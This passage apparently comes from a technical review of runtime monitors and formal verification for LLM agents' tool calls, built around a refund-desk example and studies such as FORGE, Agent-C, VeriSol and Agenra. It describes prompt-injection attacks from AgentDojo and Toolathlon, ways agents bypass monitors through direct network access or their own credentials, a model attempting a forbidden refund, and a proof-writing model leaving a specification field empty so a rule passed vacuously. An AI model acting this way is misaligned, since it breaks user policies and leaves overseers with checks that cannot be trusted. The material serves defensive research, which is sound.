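The benchmarks give such different results because they contain different kinds of attacks. Many AgentDojo attacks need a tool that the user's task does not, so even an allowlist stops them. For Toolathlon, the researchers wrote goals that misuse the task's own tools, such as changing "reject" to "strong hire" in a summary of interview feedback. The agent has to write that file anyway, and a rule about order or file names can't be used to check whether the contents are accurate. On each benchmark, more than 80% of the attacks that got past Sapien similarly depended on meaning. Payments are easier to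 check because the harm is usually visible in the recipient or the amount.

Sapien slightly reduced the number of completed tasks. On AgentDojo, agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than they did without a policy. Across 80 Toolathlon runs with the four models, they completed 43 tasks instead of 45. Agents were also slower, taking an average of 66 to 144 seconds per AgentDojo task, depending on the model, compared with 12 to 62 seconds without a policy. Most of the extra time went into writing the policy. A check that does not consult an LLM takes less than a millisecond, so a refund desk that used the same policy for every refund would have little delay.

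### Agent-C: asking whether the run can still comply

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, in which developers write rules about the order of calls. A Before rule can require that the agent has successfully looked up a customer before it fetches an order's details, and that the order belongs to that customer. An After rule can require the agent to later close any file it opens. Rules can also consult the tools' own data through read-only functions, for example to compare a refund's destination with the original payment method.

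When the model proposes a call, Agent-C translates the rules, the trace and the new call into a single logical formula, which can be true only if there is some way to continue the run that satisfies every rule. A program called Z3 then determines whether the formula can be true. If the agent tries to fetch an order before identifying the customer, nothing it does later can repair the violation, so Agent-C rejects the call. If the agent opens a file, the After rule is not yet satisfied but still can be, so Agent-C accepts the call. Z3 establishes only that a valid continuation is logically possible, not that the agent will close the file or that the closing tool works.

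After a rejection, the model tries again. With open-weight models, Agent-C can delete the rejected call and have the model generate a new one from that point. Companies that sell access to their models do not expose enough detail for this, so Agent-C resends the whole prompt to those models. If the model keeps failing, Agent-C puts an error message in the conversation instead of a call.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, in which an LLM plays the customers of a shop and an airline. They added 34 adversarial tasks. In one of the shop scenarios, a customer demands a refund to PayPal for an order paid by credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though the prompt forbade it. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a human. Results for the shop were as follows:

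| Model | Runs | Followed the rules, without → with Agent-C | Completed the task within the rules, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ordinary | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Adversarial | 23.5% → 100% | |
| GPT-5 | Ordinary | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Adversarial | 70.6% → 100% | |

The 100% figures follow from the design, as the zero did in Uppala's test of a proxy, and they apply only to the rules as the developers encoded them. The shop's policy allows refunds to "an existing gift card", but Kamath and colleagues' formula for it only checks that the payment method's name contains "gift_card". On its own, the formula would also accept someone else's gift card. The gains in completed tasks are informative but also need careful interpretation, because an agent that did what the customer wanted by breaking a rule scored nothing.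 A monitor could therefore raise the score just by steering such runs back within the rules.

### Datalog: asking what influenced the call

Palumbo and colleagues' monitor, FORGE, uses rules about influence as well as order. While the agents run, FORGE builds a graph of events: messages, tool calls and tool results. An edge connects an earlier event to a later one that may depend on it. The rules are in Datalog, a language that researchers originally developed for querying databases. One of them is:

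`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and". FORGE therefore denies an action if it sends something outside the company, untrusted material has influenced it, and it may carry secret data. Two further rules define "tainted":

`Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).`

`Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).`

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on another tainted event. The second rule is recursive, so taint can spread along a chain of any length, including from one agent to another. `HasSecret` spreads the same way.

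Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document that contains a planted instruction, then a confidential file, and then tries to email someone outside the company. The email depends on both documents. FORGE applies the rules until they produce no new facts, which always happens because the graph is finite. It derives that the email is tainted and may carry a secret, so it blocks the email. If no rule denies an action, FORGE looks for one that allows it. If there is none, it applies the operator's chosen default.

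FORGE assumes that everything the model writes depends on everything in its conversation so far. This assumption prevents FORGE from missing an influence, but can make it too strict. Under this rule, an agent that has read both documents cannot send even a harmless email outside the company.

Dependencies can also ensure that an approval or a test applies to the right thing. In one case study, a coding agent may publish its changes only if a security scan has passed since its last edit. If the agent edits the code after the scan, the scan does not depend on that edit, so FORGE blocks the publication.

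The main test used τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, with 164 airline and retail tasks and three models. Palumbo and colleagues ran every task four times per model with FORGE and four times without, keeping the written policy in the prompt each time. With FORGE, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. Most of the airline gain came from GPT-5.2, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse with FORGE. FORGE denied 246 calls, 24 of them for sending a refund to the wrong place. The denials occurred in 199 of the 1,968 runs with FORGE, and the agents still completed the task in 160 of those. FORGE explains each denial, so an agent that has skipped a step can often go back and do it.

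The benchmark's own scoring would have missed some violations because it mainly compares the final database with the expected one. In 17 retail runs without FORGE, the agent looked up products before it had identified the customer, and 13 of those runs received full marks.

### When the monitor denies a good call

A monitor can allow a call it should deny or deny one it should allow, and people notice wrong denials first because the task fails. Sapien's policies made a few tasks in a hundred fail, but other rules made far more fail. Palumbo and colleagues also ran FORGE on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an older model, and counted live attacks. All the agents in this comparison received the user's request again after each batch of tool results.

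| Rules enforced by FORGE | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| No consequential call after reading untrusted content, and no disclosure of confidential data to uncleared recipients | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Such calls allowed if, for instance, the recipient came from the user or a trusted record | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The second set of rules let through slightly more attacks than the first but allowed the agent to complete almost twice as many tasks. The same monitor enforced both sets, so most of the difference in completed tasks comes from the rules. Even with the second set, the agent's completion rate was 21 percentage points lower than without FORGE, a drop few businesses would accept for routine work.

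The harm from a wrong denial also depends on which call it stops. On Toolathlon, Sapien's agents got past 84% of denials within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 denials were followed by an allowed call, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a denial failed. Most of those denials blocked the action the user had requested, such as changing a scheduled payment, so the agent had no other way to complete the task. In one case, an exact comparison failed because the user had written "London Luxury Hotel" and the name in the database was "London Luxury".

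The refund desk would have the same difficulty with `pay`, since a Clerk has no other way to send the money. But a human can review a wrongly denied refund later, while money sent by mistake may be impossible to recover. So supporters of monitors can reasonably accept some wrong denials, provided they are rare enough for the staff to handle.

A strict policy can look good in an evaluation that counts only what it blocks. Mondl and colleagues had an LLM turn an 88-rule policy for medical records into Cedar rules, then replayed recorded agent runs through them. On ordinary tasks, the rules blocked at least 94% of the runs in which the agent tried to write to a record. The researchers attribute the high block rates to their rules covering more of the policy than an earlier hand-written set, which implemented 23 of the 88 rules. But the rules might also leave an agent hardly able to update records,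 and a replay cannot show whether they would. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate which patient it means and to get confirmation before writing. A live agent might have done both after the first denial, but the recorded runs could not change in response. Mondl and colleagues warn that if policies are too narrow, developers will turn the protection off.

### Stalled agents

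Blocking calls cannot make an agent finish its task, and denials can contribute to a stall. In the Toolathlon tests, some agents kept requesting a tool that was not on their allowlist until they reached the limit of 200 retries.

Agent-C can at least detect unfinished work. When the agent stops, Agent-C checks whether the run satisfies all the rules. If a call required by an After rule is still missing, Agent-C records that the run ended in an error, but it does not make the call. The refund desk would need a similar check outside the monitor, such as a program that runs daily to find refunds still in the state Filed or Reviewed and pass them to a human.

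### Calls the monitor does not see

All these guarantees depend on every relevant call reaching the monitor. Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action the rules forbid never runs, provided two conditions hold. Complete mediation means that every action the policy covers reaches the monitor before it takes effect. Faithful observation means that the facts the monitor uses are true and complete.

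These conditions are hard to meet. FORGE intercepts tool calls in several popular agent frameworks and web requests made through two common libraries, but code that opens its own network connection bypasses it. When one tool starts several jobs in parallel, FORGE may also decide before it has recorded all their messages. Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the tools' data, which is false wherever employees correct records by hand.

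An agent can also do harm without calling a tool. One AgentDojo attack only tries to make the agent say a particular sentence in its answer to the user, and it accounts for 36% of the successful attacks against Sapien on that benchmark. This matters less for payments, because the agent can't move money without calling a tool, though it could still mislead a customer by falsely saying that a refund has gone through. General-purpose tools are a bigger problem, because a single call to a tool that runs Python code could do almost anything, and the monitor would have only a block of code to check.

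Operators can close some of these gaps by controlling credentials. AWS's gateway applies Cedar rules only to traffic that passes through it, so an agent with its own password for the bank could bypass it. FORGE can keep the password on the monitor's side and add it to a web request only after approving the request. An agent that tried to reach the bank directly would have no password to use.

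## The case for searching for violations up to a bound

A monitor exposes a fault in a workflow only when an agent proposes the offending call. Bounded search can expose the fault before the agent starts work by trying every sequence of up to k calls that a model of the workflow allows. If the search finds a counterexample, the developer can replay it. The developer supplies only the workflow and the rule, whereas a proof for runs of any length usually also requires an invariant, an additional statement that can be hard to find.

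### Unrolling the workflow

The search replaces the agent with a small driver program. Verification engineers call this driver a harness too, but it is separate from the harness that runs an LLM. Wang, Lahiri and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Smart Contracts in Azure Blockchain*, describe the driver that VeriSol uses. It calls a contract's constructor once and then keeps choosing any public function with any arguments. A driver for the refund desk could look like this:

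```
start with no refund (state None)
repeat k times:
    choose any caller: Clerk or Supervisor
    choose any call and any amount
    if the table permits the call, carry it out; otherwise deny it
    if paid > approved, stop and report the calls so far
```

The driver contains no LLM and assumes nothing about which calls one would choose. The search therefore covers runs of up to k calls even when an attacker has completely misled the model.

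Unrolling the loop means writing out its body k times, which leaves a program with a definite end. A computer can run through all the choices one by one, or it can translate the unrolled program into a logical formula and pass that to a solver such as Z3. For five calls, the formula is:

Start(s0) ∧ Step(s0, s1) ∧ … ∧ Step(s4, s5) ∧ (Bad(s1) ∨ … ∨ Bad(s5))

The symbol ∨ means "or". Each s is a snapshot of the refund, with its state and its recorded, approved and paid amounts. Start holds if no refund exists yet, Step holds if one call can turn the first snapshot into the second, and Bad holds if paid exceeds approved. Any values that make the whole formula true describe a counterexample. If the solver proves that no such values exist, no run of up to five calls in the model breaks the rule.

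*MANTRA* (2026), which generates compliance tests for tool-using agents, uses a formula of this kind. For each step, one variable is set to either the tool called or "no call". A "no call" step leaves the state unchanged, and every later step must also be "no call", so a single formula covers runs of every length up to the bound.

### The fault in the refund table

With k = 5, the search finds a run in which the shop pays more than the Supervisor approved:

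| Call | Caller | State afterwards | Recorded | Approved | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| file, $40 | Clerk | Filed | $40 | – | – |
| review | Clerk | Reviewed | $40 | – | – |
| approve | Supervisor | Approved | $40 | $40 | – |
| edit_amount, $50 | Clerk | Approved | $50 | $40 | – |
| pay | Clerk | Paid | $50 | $40 | $50 |

All five calls match rows of the shop's table, so a monitor that enforced only the table would allow them. The specification mistakenly lets the Clerk change the amount after the Supervisor has approved it. If `pay` also compared the approved and current amounts, the shop would lose no money, but it would learn of the mistake from a customer whose refund was stuck.

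With k = 4, the search finds no violations. A refund needs four calls to reach Paid, so a four-call sequence that reaches Paid cannot also include an edit after the approval.

With six calls and two roles, the driver has 12 choices at each step, which gives 12^5 = 248,832 sequences of length five before it chooses any amounts. Only one of these sequences breaks the rule. Random testing would probably need a very large number of runs to find it, and a tester who always corrected typing errors before asking for approval would never find it.

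A computer can get through 248,832 sequences quickly, but nearly all of that work is repetition. A denied call leaves the refund as it was, and many different sequences lead to the same situation. The exact amounts don't matter either, because the rule depends only on whether the recorded amount is within or above the approved sum. Six states with two possibilities each make at most 12 abstract states. The search can go through them level by level and ignore any that it has already seen:

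| Calls made | Abstract states reached for the first time |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Filed |
| 2 | Reviewed |
| 3 | Approved with the amount within the approved sum; Rejected |
| 4 | Approved with the amount above the approved sum; Paid within it |
| 5 | Paid above the approved sum, which breaks the rule |

Only eight of the 12 are reachable, so the search has to examine just 96 combinations of abstract state, caller and call.

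Suppose the shop now forbids edits to an approved refund and runs the search again. The search reaches six abstract states, none of which breaks the rule, and finds no new ones after the fourth call. Longer runs could only revisit those six, so with the repaired table, no run of any length breaks the rule in this model. Merging repeated states let the bounded search cover every state the model can reach.

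This works so well because the model contains a single refund. If ten refunds shared a daily spending limit, the model would have to include all ten at once. With eight possibilities for each, that makes 8^10 combinations, or more than a billion, before counting the running total.

### Faults that have not happened yet

The benefit is greater when several agents work at the same time, because some faults then appear only if the agents act in a particular order. In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that share resources and send each other messages. These agents can deadlock, meaning each waits for another and none can continue. Agents following the same instructions can pass every test and still deadlock later, when they happen to act in a different order.

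In TraceFix, an LLM writes the agents' instructions in a form that a program can translate into TLA+, a language that describes a system as states and transitions. TLC, the model checker for TLA+, then explores every order in which the agents could act, within set limits on the length of message queues. When an agent can choose between actions, such as approving a document or requesting changes, TLC follows both branches, even if an LLM would almost always choose the same one. When TLC finds a violation, the LLM receives the counterexample and repairs the instructions.

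In one of the 48 test tasks, seven agents wrote a survey paper together. TLC found that a central agent could stop before another had finished its revisions, leaving three more agents stuck. After two repairs, TLC searched 7.7 million states and found no violation. Thirty of the 48 tasks passed on the first attempt, none needed more than four repairs, and every check took less than a minute.

Xia and colleagues also ran the agents and found that these repairs reduced the share of runs that stalled from 31.1% to 14.1%. In their main experiment, they traced the remaining deadlocks to agents that had not followed the steps in order. The search had covered only the written instructions, and the live monitor did not enforce the order. A refund desk has the same weakness if it checks its table in advance but has no gateway to enforce the table.

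### Replaying a counterexample

A counterexample could also be a false alarm, because the model may allow something that the real system prevents. Each counterexample is a concrete list of calls, so the developer can check it by running those calls on a test copy of the system.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, did this for five protocols that connect agents to tools and to one another. They used TLC with a limit of 12 operations and checked each rule separately, because TLC stops at the first violation and one fault could otherwise hide another. In one counterexample, which requires no action by an attacker, a session opens and closes but its login credential remains valid.

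The researchers then translated counterexamples into calls to the protocols' software. Of 55 combinations of protocol and check, 35 failed in the models, and tests of the software confirmed 12 of those. The other 23 are findings about the specifications only. Many of the 35 concern safeguards that the protocol never required, so they are gaps in its design rather than violations of its requirements. In one case, a model of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, allowed a session failure that the software's web layer prevented.

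Zheng and colleagues sort counterexamples by cause. The specification may permit the unsafe run, the model may contain behaviour that the specification does not support, or the text may be too ambiguous to tell. The rule itself can also be wrong. *Specula* (2026) reports 62 bugs that its automatically generated TLA+ models found in system code. A simpler method in the same comparison raised a false alarm because it assumed the protocol verified a certificate, which the protocol never promised to do. Bounded search removes the need to invent an invariant, but someone still has to state the right rule.

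### Searching with the live monitor's own code

A search can miss a fault if its model of the monitor differs from the monitor that runs. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) largely avoid this problem in *Agenra* by using the same functions in the search and the live monitor. They wrote the monitor's core in Lean, a programming language that also supports computer-checked proofs. The live monitor calls these functions to decide on each tool call. Before deployment, a bounded analyser calls them too, but gives them tool results from a prepared list instead of running the tools.

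Their main example is an agent that has to send the public part of a confidential report to Alice, at most once. The agent has six tools. The policy requires that a designated tool has removed the private fields, that the address comes from a particular directory, and that a reviewer has approved the exact message. At each step, the analyser tries every tool with every possible choice of earlier results as arguments. It also tries every listed outcome, including errors, and every approval the reviewer could give. The bound k limits the total number of permitted calls and approvals. Denied calls don't count towards it because they change nothing.

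Shivakumar and colleagues proved in Lean that a completed search finds exactly the states that are reachable within the bound:

s ∈ R ⟺ Reach≤k(s0, s)

R is the set of states that the search returns, and the right-hand side means that the model can get from the initial state s0 to s in at most k events. The symbol ⟺ means that each side implies the other, so the search returns exactly the states reachable in at most k events. The proof covers the search and the Lean functions, but not the Python code that translates the policy and calls the tools. That code remains part of the trusted base.

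The developer describes bad states, which must never occur, and useful ones, such as a correct delivery to Alice. If the analyser reaches a bad state, it reports the violation and the events that led there. Otherwise it returns one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| BOUNDED_SAFE | The search finished, found no bad state and found at least one useful one |
| VACUOUS | The search finished but found neither a bad state nor a useful one |
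| UNSUPPORTED | The policy or model uses something that the analyser cannot handle |
| INCONCLUSIVE | The search ran out of time or budget, or failed with an error |

VACUOUS must be a separate verdict because a workflow in which nothing useful can happen satisfies every safety property. If the shop forgot the row for approve, no refund could ever be paid, so a search of any length would find no overpayment, and a tool with only "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts would report the table as safe.

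A short bound can have the same effect. At the refund desk, no payment is possible within three calls, so the verdict for the original table would be VACUOUS at k = 3. At k = 4, a correct payment is possible but the overpayment is not, so the verdict would be BOUNDED_SAFE. At k = 5, the search would report the violation. BOUNDED_SAFE therefore holds only for the bound searched. It also rests on a single useful run, which does not show that every legitimate refund can go through.

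*Bounded Loops* (2026) recounts that Beer and colleagues described this problem in model checking in 2001. A rule of the form "if this, then that" can pass because "this" never happens. They also gave an efficient way to detect the problem, and commercial model checkers now routinely test for it. According to *Bounded Loops*, the hand-written checks in most agent harnesses have no equivalent test.

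The verdicts made a practical difference in Agenra's tests. Of 24 searches with a small budget, nine were safe, eight were vacuous and seven ran out of budget. In the report task, the search was vacuous at bounds four and five because a delivery takes six events: reading the report, removing its private fields, looking up Alice's record, extracting her address, getting approval and sending the message.

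Search time rises steeply with the bound. At bound six, the analyser visited 66,575 nodes, each representing one point in one possible run, and took 0.8 seconds. At bound eight, it visited 12,334,711 nodes and took 154 seconds, so allowing two more events multiplied the number of nodes by about 185. If this growth continued, bound ten would take roughly eight hours. Unlike the refund search, the analyser doesn't merge repeated states. It keeps the full history of each run because checking the policy requires knowing where each argument came from.

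Smaller workflows take much less computation to analyse. A model of supplier payments needed only 54 nodes at bound four, and the analysis took less than a tenth of a second. When the researchers weakened the model's permissions, the analyser found a violation, which they reproduced with the tools. They also built a second analyser that translates part of the monitor into formulas for the Z3 solver. The direct search was faster in all 126 comparisons on application models.

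### Checking the workflow graph

Many developers have no formal model of their workflow to search, but some have already described it in code. In several agent frameworks, the developer lays out the work as a graph whose nodes are steps, such as a call to an LLM, a tool or a human reviewer, and whose edges show which step can follow which. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that extracts this graph from four frameworks: LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK.

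Agentproof then makes six structural checks:

- The agent can reach every exit from the start.
- Every step that the agent can reach has some path to an exit.
- No step other than an exit is a dead end.
- Every edge out of a routing step has a condition attached.
- The graph contains a human step, if the developer requires one.
- Every tool step lists its tools.

When a check fails, Agentproof reports a path that shows the fault, if such a path exists. One of the test workflows sorts incoming emails, drafts replies and sends them. Its developer forgot to connect the draft step for normal emails to the sending step. Agentproof reported the path from the start through the classifier and the router to the draft step, where the workflow silently stops. Testers who tried only urgent emails would not have noticed the fault.

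These checks need no bound on the length of a run, because a graph has a finite number of nodes and a search that marks the nodes it has visited covers paths of every length. The search is also fast. Agentproof checked a graph of 5,000 nodes in about a tenth of a second, and the workflows in the study had only 5 to 12 nodes.

Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows. Five had structural defects, and ten lacked a human step that the policy required. These figures do not show how common such defects are in practice, because the researchers wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included known mistakes. They also consider some of the missing human steps debatable, since not every low-risk task needs a reviewer.

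Another of their tests compares graph search with watching the agent run. They wrote 15 rules about the order of steps, such as requiring human review after an agent drafts an email. They checked the rules against the graphs and against ten random runs of each workflow. The graph search found one missing review that the random runs did not expose.

But a graph check cannot account for the data that passes between steps. In the faulty refund workflow, every path to pay goes through the Supervisor's approval, so the workflow would pass Agentproof's strictest check on human steps, which looks for any path that reaches a sensitive tool without one. Detecting the overpayment requires comparing $50 with $40, and the graph contains no amounts. The basic version of the check is weaker, because a human step anywhere in the graph satisfies it, even on an unrelated branch.

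The graph also omits the conditions that determine which branch a run takes, so Agentproof may report a path that could never occur. In LangGraph, Agentproof recognises human steps by looking for "human" in their names, so it would miss a reviewer called "manager_signoff" and accept a step called "human_review" that approves everything automatically. Some frameworks let an agent change the graph during a run, and the earlier result may then no longer apply. If a developer lets an agent choose freely from a set of tools, the graph has little structure to check.

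Developers can make more errors detectable by declaring what each step reads and writes. *FAOPs* (Shanghooshabad, 2026) describes a compiler that rejects a workflow if a step reads a field that no earlier step has produced. The compiler can also check that every branch can run under the declared conditions. To catch the refund fault, however, a program has to track the amounts, as the bounded search does.

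### Longer runs and unexpected results

Critics of bounded search object that it proves nothing about runs longer than k. A search that stopped at four calls would have missed the refund desk's fault, and a developer who does not know about a fault cannot tell which bound would reveal it. Agents may also make hundreds of calls in a run, far more than Agenra's analyser can explore.

Supporters reply that most faults need only a few calls and participants. Zheng and colleagues make this argument for their small models, and point out that known incidents with agent protocols often involve just one or two tools. This is a sensible reason to start with a small bound, but it rests largely on faults that people have already found, which are likely to be the easier ones to find. Wang and colleagues' search found a fault that takes at least six calls to set up in AssetTransfer, a sample they describe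 as well tested.

A larger bound is the obvious remedy if computing resources permit. A quota can work better because it limits the length of a run. The refund table allows any number of edits, so its runs have no maximum length. If the shop allowed at most three edits per refund, the longest run would be file, review, approve, pay and three edits. A search with k = 7 would then cover every possible run of permitted calls. In Agenra's report task, each permission has a quota of one, so no run can contain more than six permitted tool calls, although the bound must also allow for approvals.

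In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, Metere (2026) proposes taking the bound from the system that runs the agent. That system holds a limited number of transactions in a buffer, and the search covers every sequence that fits in it. With D kinds of permitted action and one extra symbol for anything else, there are (D+1)^K sequences of length K. Ten kinds of action and a length of eight give 11^8, or about 214 million, sequences. The buffer provides a natural limit, but it answers the objection only if events that have left the buffer can no longer affect whether a later call is safe. That condition could easily fail, for example if the safety of a payment today depends on an approval from last week.

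A search also depends on which tool results its model includes, and a larger bound does not make up for a missing one. Suppose the bank sends the $40 but its reply gets lost. The pay tool reports a failure, the refund stays Approved, and the agent tries again, so the customer receives $80. If the model assumes that no money is sent when the tool reports a failure, the search cannot find the double payment at any bound. Once the developer adds "money sent, reply lost" to the possible results, the search finds it in five calls: file, review, approve, pay, pay.

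Replay does not solve this problem, because it can only test sequences the search has already produced. Shivakumar and colleagues reduced the risk by taking the modelled results from the outputs of a local test service, including its error messages. But a bank's server may fail in ways a local copy never does, so the developer still has to think about what could go wrong.

Workflow design can make some of these unknown results harmless. Agenra uses up the permission for a call before it runs the tool, and does not restore it if the tool reports a failure. A refund desk that did the same would never pay twice after a lost reply. If a payment really had failed, staff would have to check with the bank before trying again.

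## The case for proving a rule for runs of any length

An agent can run past any bound, however large. Supporters of proof think this matters most under attack, because attackers adapt. Tiffany and colleagues assume an attacker who can make the agent propose any tool call by corrupting its stored memory or even altering the model's weights. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google monitor for command-line agents and assumes that the attacker also knows the whole policy. Such an attacker could look for a violation just beyond the length the developers searched.

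Sistla and colleagues give an example of a rule that fails because it covers only a fixed number of steps. An agent must not upload a company's confidential inventory, so a developer forbids it to upload any file that it copied from the inventory. The agent can still copy the inventory to a temporary file, copy that file to a report and upload the report. A second rule could cover two copies, but not three. If m kinds of action can copy data and the rule language has no recursion, covering chains of up to k copies takes m + m² + … + m^k patterns. For three kinds of action and four copies, that is 120 patterns, and a chain of five copies matches none of them. Only a result that covers sequences of every length can rule out violations in chains longer than the limit.

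### One step at a time

Such a result seems to require checking infinitely many runs, but an inductive invariant reduces the work to single calls. An inductive invariant is a statement that is true at the start and that every allowed call keeps true. In the notation of the bounded search, a statement Inv proves a rule if it meets three conditions:

1. Start(s) → Inv(s)
2. Inv(s) ∧ Step(s, s′) → Inv(s′)
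3. Inv(s) → ¬Bad(s)

The arrow means "implies", and s′ is the snapshot one call after s. The first condition makes Inv true before any calls. The second then makes it true after one call, and therefore after any number of calls. The third ensures that no snapshot satisfying Inv breaks the rule. None of the conditions depends on the length of a run, and a solver can check each separately.

The rule itself is often too weak to serve as Inv. The repaired refund table bars edit_amount in the state Approved, so no run can overpay. But the rule also holds in a snapshot where an Approved refund has $50 recorded and $40 approved, because nobody has paid anything yet. A single call to `pay` would then break the rule. The repaired desk can never reach this snapshot, but the second condition covers every snapshot that satisfies Inv, reachable or not. The developer therefore needs a stronger Inv that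 excludes this snapshot.

### Finding the invariant by elimination

Finding that statement used to require an expert. VeriSol, the verifier that Wang, Lahiri and colleagues built for Microsoft's blockchain workflows, finds many invariants automatically. *Formal Specification and Verification of Smart Contracts for Azure Blockchain* (2018) explains the method, which works as follows:

1. Conjecture many simple facts, without worrying about whether they are true.
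2. Drop any that are false at the start.
3. Assume that all the remaining facts hold, consider every possible call, and drop each fact that some call can break.
4. Repeat the third step until a round drops nothing.

Each fact may depend on others, so when VeriSol drops one, it has to test the rest again without that assumption. The list is finite and only gets shorter, so the process always ends. The remaining facts together form an inductive invariant. VeriSol then checks whether this invariant is strong enough to prove the assertions.

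The same procedure works on the repaired refund table. Let the approved sum be $0 until the Supervisor approves something, and let "the amount" mean the recorded amount, or the amount paid once the refund is Paid. There are four candidates:

| Candidate | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The amount is within the approved sum in every state | Dropped | `file` records $40 while the approved sum is $0 |
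| It is within the approved sum in Reviewed | Dropped | `edit_amount` can raise the amount to $50 before any approval |
| It is within the approved sum in Approved | Kept | `approve` sets the approved sum to the recorded amount, and no call can then change either while the refund is Approved |
| It is within the approved sum in Paid | Kept | `pay` sends the recorded amount, which the third candidate keeps within the approved sum, and no call leaves Paid |

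A second round assumes only the last two candidates and drops neither. Those two are enough to prove the shop's rule. Only `pay` sends money and it always moves the refund to Paid, so the amount paid is zero in every other state. In Paid, the fourth candidate is the rule itself. The fourth candidate fails without the third, even though the third concerns refunds that nobody has paid yet.

The proof fails on the original table, which lets the Clerk edit an Approved refund. In the first round, `edit_amount` violates the third candidate. The fourth remains because that round still assumes the third. The second round no longer does, so `pay` can send $50 against an approval of $40, which violates the fourth candidate too. The failed proof alone does not show that the shop can lose money, because the list of candidates might have lacked a fact that the proof needed. The bounded search shows that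 it can, by finding the five-call run that overpays.

For a single refund, the bounded search also covered every possible run once it merged repeated states. Induction has a clearer advantage when refunds share a daily spending limit, because a search can check that limit only by modelling all the refunds together. Suppose `pay` denies any payment that would take the day's total over the limit. Then "the total is within the limit" is an inductive invariant. Only `pay` and the nightly reset change the total, so the developer has two steps to check, however many refunds the desk handles.

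VeriSol would not have found the refund invariant on its own. Its built-in candidate invariants can only express that two things, such as two roles or a state and a constant, are equal or unequal. A developer would have to add candidates that compare amounts.

### VeriSol's results

VeriSol translates a contract into Boogie, a simpler language designed for verification, and gives one of three verdicts:

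- **Fully verified:** the inferred invariant proves every assertion for any number of transactions.
- **Refuted:** a bounded search found a counterexample.
- **Verified up to k:** VeriSol could not complete a proof, but the search found no violation within k transactions.

The last verdict can mean either that a longer run violates the rule or that the tool lacked the right candidate. A developer can respond by raising k or suggesting more candidates.

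Wang and colleagues tested VeriSol on all 11 sample applications that Microsoft shipped with its Workbench. VeriSol found defects in four, and Microsoft's developers confirmed all four as real bugs. After repairs, VeriSol fully verified all 11 contracts, ten without manual help, in an average of 1.7 seconds. The samples are small demonstration programs, so these times would not carry over to large systems. But the refund desk is even smaller, and many business workflows have a similar structure of states, roles and a few stored values.

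One of the four defects was in AssetTransfer, where a permitted caller could make a permitted call and leave the sale in a state that the policy did not list for that call. Reaching the defect takes at least six transactions, because a sale has to go through an offer, an inspection and an appraisal before the final confirmations.

PingPongGame, the contract that needed manual help, involves two contracts that call each other back and forth. One transaction can therefore contain a chain of calls of any length, so reasoning from one transaction to the next is not enough. The researchers had to write a summary of what the repeated calls could have changed by the time they finished. The same difficulty would arise if two of an agent's tools could call each other back and forth.

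Wang and colleagues also verified a governance contract, which took more work. According to Microsoft Research, such contracts control how members join, leave and vote in a consortium, a group of organisations that share a private blockchain. Properties of a membership list usually apply to every member, however many there are, so the proof needed quantified invariants, which are statements of the form "for every member x, …". VeriSol's candidate invariants included none of this form, so the researchers wrote them by hand. A company would face the same task if it wanted to prove that every payment its agents had ever made had a matching approval.

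### Proofs that allow the model to propose anything

VeriSol's proofs allow any user to call any function, as does the driver in a bounded search. The equivalent for agents is the unconstrained agent model, which assumes that the model may propose any call at any time. Real models are far more predictable, but a proof that covers every possible proposal also covers any proposal they make.

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, used this assumption to verify PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents. They worked in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In their code, the model is a method that returns an action but has no body:

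`method GetActionFromLLM(c, v) returns (action: Action)`

Nothing in the code restricts the result, so Dafny has to prove each property for every value of the type Action. Verification engineers call such an unrestricted value "havoc". The type allows only four kinds of action, and a small piece of unverified code turns the model's output into one of them.

Moon and Varshney proved that three things hold throughout every run:

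- Every file that the agent reads is inside its workspace folder.
- Every tool that it calls is on an allowlist.
- The number of steps stays within a fixed maximum.

The proof compares two state machines. An abstract one contains only events that the policy permits, and a more detailed one describes PocketFlow's dispatch loop, the code that receives each action and decides what to run. Moon and Varshney show that the two machines start in matching states and that whenever the detailed machine takes a step, the abstract one can take a matching step in response to the same action. A rejected action counts as a step with no external effect. By induction, every run of the detailed machine has a permitted counterpart. Dafny then compiles the verified code into Python.

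Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked them. In four runs on two example agents, Dafny accepted every final proof. Checking took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, so writing the proofs took far more computation than checking them.

One of the specifications, however, left out the behaviour it was supposed to restrict. The second example agent retrieved documents, but the template the models had to fill in had a field for tool calls and none for document reads. When the specification-writing model could see the agent's code, it identified the mismatch and left the tool-call field empty throughout. The condition "every tool call is on the allowlist" was then true because no tool calls were recorded, and the document reads went unchecked. The specification still passed three automatic tests for parsing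 errors, empty specifications and undetected mistakes. When the model could not see the code, it recorded the document reads as tool calls, so the allowlist condition applied to them.

The three PocketFlow rules are also easier to enforce than the refund rule. A program can check the path to decide whether to allow a file read, and it needs only a counter to enforce the step limit. No other permitted call can undermine these checks the way `edit_amount` undermined the Supervisor's approval. The proof adds assurance that the dispatch loop applies the checks to every action.

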